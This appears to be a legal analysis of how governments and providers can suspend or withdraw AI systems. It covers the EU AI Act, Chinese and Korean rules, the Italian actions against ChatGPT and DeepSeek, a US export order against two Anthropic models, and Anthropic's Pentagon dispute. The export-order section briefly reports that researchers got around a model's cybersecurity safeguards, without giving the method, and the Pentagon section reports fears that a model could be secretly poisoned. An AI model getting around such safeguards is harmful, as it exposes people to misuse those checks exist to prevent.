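The Act's strictest duties cover high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and safety components of some regulated products. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a vendor with "reason to consider" that such a system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The vendor must also tell its distributors and deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the vendor must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

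Deployers have a similar duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create such a danger. It must also inform the vendor or distributor and the authority without undue delay.

These thresholds are low enough that an employer that finds a suspicious pattern in its shortlists has to stop using the tool before anyone has proved discrimination, and the article sets no rule for when it may start again. Article 20 also doesn't require a vendor to warn its customers before disabling a faulty system. A law meant to protect the public can therefore cut off a business as suddenly as a provider's terms can.

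*Article 99* of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for vendors or deployers that breach their duties. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The Act doesn't fine a company for switching off a safe system, so a company unsure whether its system is safe has a financial reason to switch it off.

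### How a national authority removes a system

If the vendor does nothing, a national market surveillance authority can step in. These authorities also check products such as toys and machinery. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* sets out the procedure:

1. The authority needs "sufficient reason" to consider that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
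2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. The company gets at most 15 working days, or less if other product law sets a shorter limit.
3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority restricts, withdraws or recalls the system itself, and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For a practice that the Act bans outright, the period is 30 days.

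Other countries' authorities must then take appropriate measures in their own markets, so one country's decision can spread across the EU.

The company gets much better procedural protection than Belo did. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires an authority to state the "exact grounds" for its order and explain how, and by when, the company can challenge it. The authority must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

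Ten working days for a hearing and 15 for a correction add up to five weeks, which begin only after an evaluation that has no deadline. The right to be heard belongs to the company that the order concerns, so if an authority dealt only with the vendor, hundreds of employers could lose the tool without having a say.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus, an EU law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the duties on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

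| Power or duty | Applies from | Before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' and deployers' duties (Articles 20 and 26), for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |
| National authorities' procedure (Article 79) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power over general-purpose models (Article 93) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
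| Fines on providers of those models (Article 101) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Authorities have had the power to remove systems since August 2026, but most of the rules that would justify using it aren't in force yet. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the procedure is for dangerous high-risk systems, banned systems, and dangerous systems that break the transparency rules. Until December 2027, an authority will probably be able to use it only against the last two.

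Many high-risk systems may remain exempt from the Act for longer. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor could therefore make its first sale in November 2027 and keep selling the same tool for years. The exemption doesn't cover the Act's bans, and high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

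### The Commission's power over chatbots and models

National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office, an arrangement that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as a hybrid. The Omnibus enlarged the AI Office's role. The office now has sole responsibility for most systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It is also responsible for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise other systems, such as a hiring tool that an independent firm builds on Claude.

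The AI Office has the same corrective powers as a national authority, ranging from requiring a warning label on a system to "rendering it inoperable". Before it decides that a company has broken the Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and, within limits, let the company see the case file. The company can offer binding commitments to end the case. If the company ignores an order, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income for each day of delay.

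The AI Office has to publish these decisions, including the parties' names and the main content. Over time, they could clarify what a vague rule means, which private suspensions almost never do.

The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million. The Commission must give the provider a hearing before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

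It's less clear what the Commission must show before requesting a withdrawal. It may request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from a very capable model. For withdrawal, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would argue that the harsher measure can't require less evidence. The Commission could answer that the drafters attached the evaluation condition only to risk-reduction measures.

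The Act also defines withdrawal and recall for an AI *system*, while Article 93 applies both words to a *model*. A provider asked to recall a model would need to know whether that means closing the API or making every business that built on the model disable its product.

Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* confirms that providers of general-purpose models have the right to exact grounds and a hearing. Their customers don't get their own hearing, although withdrawing a model could stop thousands of products from working.

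### China orders the provider to act

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English through AGORA, combine statute and contract. Article 9 requires providers to sign a service agreement with each registered user. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activities to take measures "in accordance with laws and agreements", including warnings, limits on functions, and suspending or ending the service. The provider must also keep records and report the user to the authorities.

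Anthropic may suspend a customer for breaking the law, but a Chinese provider must act when a user does so. It can choose a warning over a ban, and the article doesn't specify when each is appropriate or how sure the provider must be. It also doesn't require the provider to hear the user first.

The list of illegal content makes this more worrying. Article 4 covers material that endangers national security, but also material "harming the nation's image" and "fake and harmful information". OpenAI's ban on harmful activity is about as vague, but the company doesn't normally report violators to the state. If a Chinese provider fails to act and then refuses to make corrections, or if the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend its service. It therefore has good reason to cut off users in doubtful cases.

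Article 15 of the Chinese rules requires providers to have a complaints process and to disclose how long a response will take, which is more than American contracts require. A banned user could presumably use that process, though the article doesn't mention bans.

The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. When a foreign service doesn't comply, the internet regulator notifies other bodies under Article 20 to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* describes rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, that add to the 2023 measures.

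### South Korea, California and New York

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the Ministry of Science and ICT can suspend a service that threatens safety. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, refers more generally to a "suspension or corrective order". Article 40, the underlying provision, covers stopping or correcting a violation, so a company that could fix the problem without stopping the service would have a good argument against a complete shutdown.

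The fines are small, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,000) according to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm. A large foreign company might care more about the ministry's displeasure than about the fine. The ministry has said it will generally put off investigations and fines for at least the first year, so observers have had little chance to see how it would use its powers.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives officials no power to withdraw a model, so a developer could pay the penalty and leave the model online.

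New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't contain a withdrawal power either. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, and the final law relies on disclosure, incident reports and fines. The US government used export controls when it took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

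### Orders that governments have actually used

The best-known orders against chatbots came from regulators using older laws. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that OpenAI had to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data for training, didn't properly inform people, and had no way to check users' ages. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT for people in Italy without processing what they typed, so it blocked access from Italy, though the order didn't mention closing the service.

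The Garante acted urgently, and OpenAI's managers met it by video the following week. In April the Garante published a list of changes that would allow the service to return, so OpenAI, unlike many banned ChatGPT users, knew what it had to fix. OpenAI added privacy information, a way to object to the use of data for training, and an age check, and ChatGPT came back on 28 April. Every Italian user had lost access for about four weeks, including those with no complaint about their data.

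The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. On 28 January 2025 it asked the company what personal data it collected and where it kept the data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The order didn't affect Italian firms running DeepSeek's R1 model on their own servers, which they could still do without sending DeepSeek any data because the company had released the model's weights.

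South Korea's privacy regulator took a milder approach in February 2025. DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads of its app while it addressed the regulator's concerns, but existing users could keep using it. In EU terms, this was a withdrawal without a recall. Downloads resumed in late April.

Indonesia's communications authority blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children without consent. Malaysia's blocked it a day later, and the Philippines' followed within a week. Malaysia's regulator had sent the companies behind Grok two notices, and complained that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. All three countries lifted their blocks within about a month, after the companies promised or introduced safeguards.

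These blocks cut off people using Grok to fix a spreadsheet as well as people making fake nudes, though both could get around them with a virtual private network. The blocks may have been more useful for putting pressure on the companies than for preventing abuse. Banning individual users would not have put the same pressure on them, because the problem was how the product worked for everyone.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has specifically banned AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Because Grok is built into X, a very large platform, the AI Office would handle any case against it.

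The Omnibus lists usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. A provider that publishes a ban on fake nudes and never enforces it will therefore find it harder to defend the whole product. This gives providers a legal reason to cut off individual users, since enforcing their terms can help them keep their systems on the market.

### Statute and contract compared

The table compares a European authority's order, a Chinese provider's duty, and Anthropic's business terms. The European order usually removes a product, while the other two deal with a particular user or customer.

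| | EU authority, Article 79 | Chinese provider, Article 14 | Anthropic, business terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A danger to health, safety or rights, plus a breach of the Act | A user's illegal activities | Breach, security risk, illegality, higher cost or a vendor's withdrawal |
| Decision-maker | Public authority | Provider, under a legal duty | Anthropic |
| Evidence needed | "Sufficient reason" to investigate; a finding of breach to order a remedy | The provider must "discover" the activity | Reasonable belief |
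| Notice | Exact grounds and at least 10 working days to respond, unless urgent | None specified | Reasonable efforts, timing unclear |
| Scope | The system, in one country and possibly the whole EU | The user | Any part or all of the customer's service |
| Review | Remedies under national law; objections from other states or the Commission | Provider's complaints process | Appeal to Anthropic, then a legal claim |
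| Remedy for a mistake | The order can be lifted or overturned; compensation depends on national law | None specified | Access restored; no liability for a suspension the clause covers |
| Speed | Weeks or months, but immediate in an emergency | No time limit specified | Same day |

Article 79 has the best provisions for giving reasons and reviewing decisions, while Anthropic's terms allow much faster action. That speed matters more when someone is using a stolen account to attack a hospital than when a product has worked badly for a year. In the second case, waiting two more weeks to hear from the vendor adds relatively little harm and might prevent a serious mistake.

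Statutory powers can also take effect through the contract. Anthropic's terms let it suspend customers when the law prohibits it from serving them, so most businesses would learn of a government order through an email from Anthropic. Anthropic would have the right to be told the exact grounds for the order and to have a hearing, while the customer would have only its rights under the contract.

### A hiring tool that discriminates

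Suppose a small German firm sells 200 employers a tool, built on Claude, that ranks job applicants. One employer tests it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with matched qualifications. The tool shortlists 300 of the men and 180 of the women, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

The employer can stop using the tool the same afternoon. If the employer tells Anthropic, Anthropic can suspend the vendor immediately if it reasonably believes that the vendor or its users are breaking discrimination law. All 200 employers then lose the tool at once. If the vendor runs other products through the same account, the customers of those products lose access too.

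Without such a report, Anthropic probably wouldn't notice the bias. Its classifiers screen for requests about things like weapons and hacking, and a request to rank ten CVs is ordinary office work. The bias shows up only when someone compares many rankings. Even a suspension might not end the discrimination. If the vendor's own scoring instructions are the cause, the vendor could move the tool to another company's model and keep using them.

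The AI Act wouldn't help much today. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rules start to apply to the category of high-risk systems that includes hiring tools. Until then, the vendor has no duty under Article 20 to disable the tool, and the employer has none under Article 26 to suspend it. A data protection authority could restrict the processing of applicants' data, as the Garante did with ChatGPT, and rejected women could sue the employers under existing discrimination law.

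If the vendor instead first sold the tool in January 2028, the employer that ran the test would have to suspend the tool and report it. The vendor would have to fix or disable it immediately and tell the other 199 employers. If it didn't, it could be fined up to €120,000, because its turnover is €4 million and a small firm faces the lower of the two limits.

A vendor that insisted its tool was fair could delay this for months. The process would last 11 weeks if the authority took six weeks to evaluate the tool, two to hear the vendor and three to wait for a correction. In that time, the tool would rank nearly 219,000 more people if each of the other 199 employers screened 100 applicants a week. An authority with results like these should consider using its emergency power and hearing the vendor afterwards.

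The authority's order would stop the tool from returning on another company's model. The authority would also have to inform the public if it withdrew the tool. Rejected applicants might then learn that they had grounds for a claim, though neither the order nor a suspension by Anthropic would give them a second interview.

The outcome would be worst if the vendor had made its first sale in November 2027. The tool would then stay outside the high-risk rules unless its design changed significantly. Fixing the bias might require such a change, which would bring the tool under the Act and make the vendor pay for full compliance. A vendor worried about that cost would have a reason not to fix the bias.

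## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide in an evening with a letter to one company. That is much faster than the EU's procedure normally allows. The department had no statute written for withdrawing AI systems, so it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad.

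### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers as safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

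Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the problem with senior officials on Thursday.

*A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true. Officials may have spent hours discussing a weakness that Amodei thought was minor, without telling him they considered it a national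 security threat.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered, for example, a bank in Paris, a Canadian student in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

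Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By midnight it had switched off both models for everyone, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 US institutions. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, who for two weeks had needed a licence to use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

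Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes some sense, because the government could choose who used it, whereas Fable 5 was for everyone and its safety depended on the classifiers.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique Amazon reported more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own researchers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had just found inadequate.

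Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been offline about six times as long as it had been available. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

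Anthropic has also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. It describes the wider industry standard it wants as voluntary, but a company can't easily refuse the government's next request when the government has just taken its best product offline.

### The dispute over the danger

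Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Anthropic argued that the bypass exposed nothing new. It tested other public models, including weaker ones, and found that they could do the same work, which was routine for people who defend computer systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

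The government's better argument is that if Amazon could get past the safeguards a little within two days, someone else might eventually get past them completely. Only those safeguards keep a Fable 5 user from abilities that Anthropic itself had considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no way to bypass them completely. It also doubted that any provider can make a model impossible to bypass, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

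Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence, but the government has never published its evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said the job of assessment belonged to another part of the department, CAISI.

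### How an export rule reached a chatbot

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It usually does this by publishing rules that bind every exporter, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

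Under US law, an American company that shows a controlled chip design to a German engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting the design to Germany. This is called a deemed export, and it explains how an export order could apply to people inside the United States.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries.

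Outside lawyers mostly doubted that using a hosted model is an export. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself had said that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

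The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

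Another theory treats the models' answers as the controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought this was arguable for outputs that help someone carry out a cyberattack, and he considered the government's legal framework at least plausible. But he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, in which Lutnick placed controls on the two models as a whole rather than on a category of answers. The theory might cover working attack code, but it can't easily cover ordinary answers such as recipes.

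The order was also much broader than its stated reason. It used a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to ban Canadians and Danes. A narrower ban would have been easier to evade, because spies can pretend to be from another country, but that argument would also justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful online service.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office, four members of the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that "is-informed" letters don't need one. That may be true of the usual letters about chips, but it doesn't explain why the department could skip the process when it also relied on its power over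 emerging technologies.

### Who could review the order

Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it could hardly have done so for every foreign user. The export rules also allow appeals to the under secretary, Kessler. He would have been reviewing a letter from his own boss, and the order would have stayed in force unless he agreed to pause it.

The order could be challenged in court, but with more difficulty than most agency decisions. The 2018 act largely exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency's reasoning. A challenger mainly has to show instead that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

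Legion LegalTech, an American startup with employees in Canada, had built its litigation software on Fable 5. It sued the government on 23 June to undo the order, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It argued, among other things, that Congress must clearly authorise a decision this important. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

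Courts have difficulty reviewing an order this short because it can end before a judge gets to the main question. The threat of another order is still useful to the government. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for new models. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limit without issuing a public order that anyone could challenge.

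### How the order reached customers

For business customers, the order took effect as a suspension under Anthropic's own terms, which exclude liability for the suspension. That may be why Legion sued the government and not Anthropic.

The contract fits some of these customers badly. Suppose a firm in Ohio has 40 employees, all US citizens. Lutnick's letter did not prohibit Anthropic from serving them, so the firm could argue that the legal ground for suspension never applied to it. Anthropic would answer that it reasonably believed it would break the law if it kept the model running without knowing who was using it. That belief was surely reasonable on the first night. The argument would be less convincing two weeks later if the firm had offered to prove its employees' citizenship. But Anthropic would still have had to build a system for checking, and the firm could probably recover very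 little.

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), relaying a Forbes report, said Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. That deadline fell ten days before the controls ended, so subscribers had to choose between cancelling and waiting without a date for the model's return.

When access returned, most subscribers could at first use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly limit at no extra cost. Anthropic planned to end this allowance on 7 July but kept it until 19 July, according to its *Claude Fable 5 on your plan*. When Anthropic announced return dates for other customers, it gave no fixed date for those who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

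### Scoring the episode

The table has separate grades for how the government treated Anthropic and how Anthropic treated its customers. The grades are judgments, and the grade for speed depends on how dangerous the bypass was.

| | Government to Anthropic | Anthropic to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Poor: legal grounds but no specific facts | Good: a public explanation the same day |
| Notice | Poor: 90 minutes or several hours, depending on the account | Poor: none, though Anthropic had little time to give any |
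| Scope | Poor: every foreign national, from any country | Fair: every user, but only two models |
| Speed | Good for an emergency | Good: offline within hours |
| Review | Poor: no independent review before the order ended | Poor: Anthropic couldn't lift the order on appeal |
| Restoration | Fair: 18 days, without published criteria | Good: access from the next day, later for cloud customers |

The US government explained its order no better than a private company explains a suspension. Anthropic complained that Lutnick gave no details of the security concern, and Belo had said something similar about Anthropic two months earlier. The EU's procedure would have given Anthropic exact grounds and, normally, a hearing first, so the protection comes from the required procedure rather than from public authority itself.

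Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models. In its statement, it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in asking for this after losing its best product, but Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the letter. Anthropic could apply the standards in its statement to its own suspension clause.

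*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a process in which an independent agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, could then impose a temporary measure, and would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. A narrow bypass might lead only to a patch and closer monitoring. Under that timetable, the agency would have finished its first check of Amazon's claim by about 15 June.

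The government might still have ordered a shutdown. Nobody outside it knows how strong its evidence was, and one case can't show how often officials would use such a power wisely or misuse it. Anthropic was also an unusual target. It was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which makes the government's motives harder to judge, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. It could send engineers to Washington within days, while a small developer under the same order might have waited much longer than 18 days for anyone to review its fix.

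## Negotiating usage limits with a government customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before the June export order, over two prohibitions in a usage policy. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping the two prohibitions. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, so in this case the customer cut off the provider. Two federal courts have ruled on that decision under different statutes and reached opposite results.

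### The policy Anthropic wrote for the military

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the defence department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

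For two years the government seemed content with this. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

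In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Such a clause removes any limit stricter than the law. The department still has to obey statutes and the Constitution, but its own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what they allow. The supplier also agrees in advance to any use that Congress later permits.

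### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats conflicted, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous for the government to buy and the second treated it as essential.

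Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

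The formal designation came on 3 March and was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael called Anthropic "hostile" and an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the California court decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under one of the two statutes he had used. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay. On 27 August she gave summary judgment, which a court can do without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute. She ruled that:

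- the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment
- it had denied Anthropic due process by acting before the company could respond
- Hegseth had no power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, as the government conceded
- Anthropic didn't fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, and the department had skipped required steps and given reasons that appeared to be pretexts
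- nine agencies, including the department itself, had no lawful authority for their orders to stop using Anthropic's products

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers and some of its claims against particular agencies. Lin did not rule on Anthropic's arguments about viewpoint discrimination or about property rights in its existing contracts.

Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her order doesn't require it to buy Claude, renew a contract or accept any usage limit, and it may end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Anthropic won the right to compete for government work without the label. Lin didn't decide whether Anthropic's two limits were sensible, or whether a government should ever agree to such limits.

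### Limits that Anthropic couldn't enforce

The district court found that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't see the department's prompts. Software in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. It can only offer a new model, which the department and its cloud companies test before letting anyone use it.

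If an analyst used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would find out only if someone told it. It could then complain, bring a claim against the platform company that had accepted the policy, or decline to supply the next model. The existing model would keep working, because Anthropic could not cut off the government customer the way it could suspend all of Belo's accounts at once.

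One incident in the record shows how the limits worked in practice. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, citing media reports that Anthropic put into the record. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to stop it.

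A contractual limit still has some value, because contractors have lawyers who read their agreements, and an official who wants to break a written promise may have to explain why. But the finding weakens both sides' arguments. The department can't plausibly say that a clause would switch off a model in the middle of a battle, and Anthropic can't say that the clause would reliably have prevented mass surveillance, since it would depend on the honesty of the people it was meant to restrain.

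The government's account of the danger changed as these facts came out. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates. By the summer the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the real fear, signing the clause in February wouldn't have removed it.

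### The designation that still stands

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to such designations go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which denied a stay in April. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

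On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
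| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |
| Appeal | Government's appeal against the March injunction, on hold in August | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, filed on 13 October |

The majority's decision rested largely on the difference in wording between the two statutes. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a company can "manipulate" its product without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes his explanation that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

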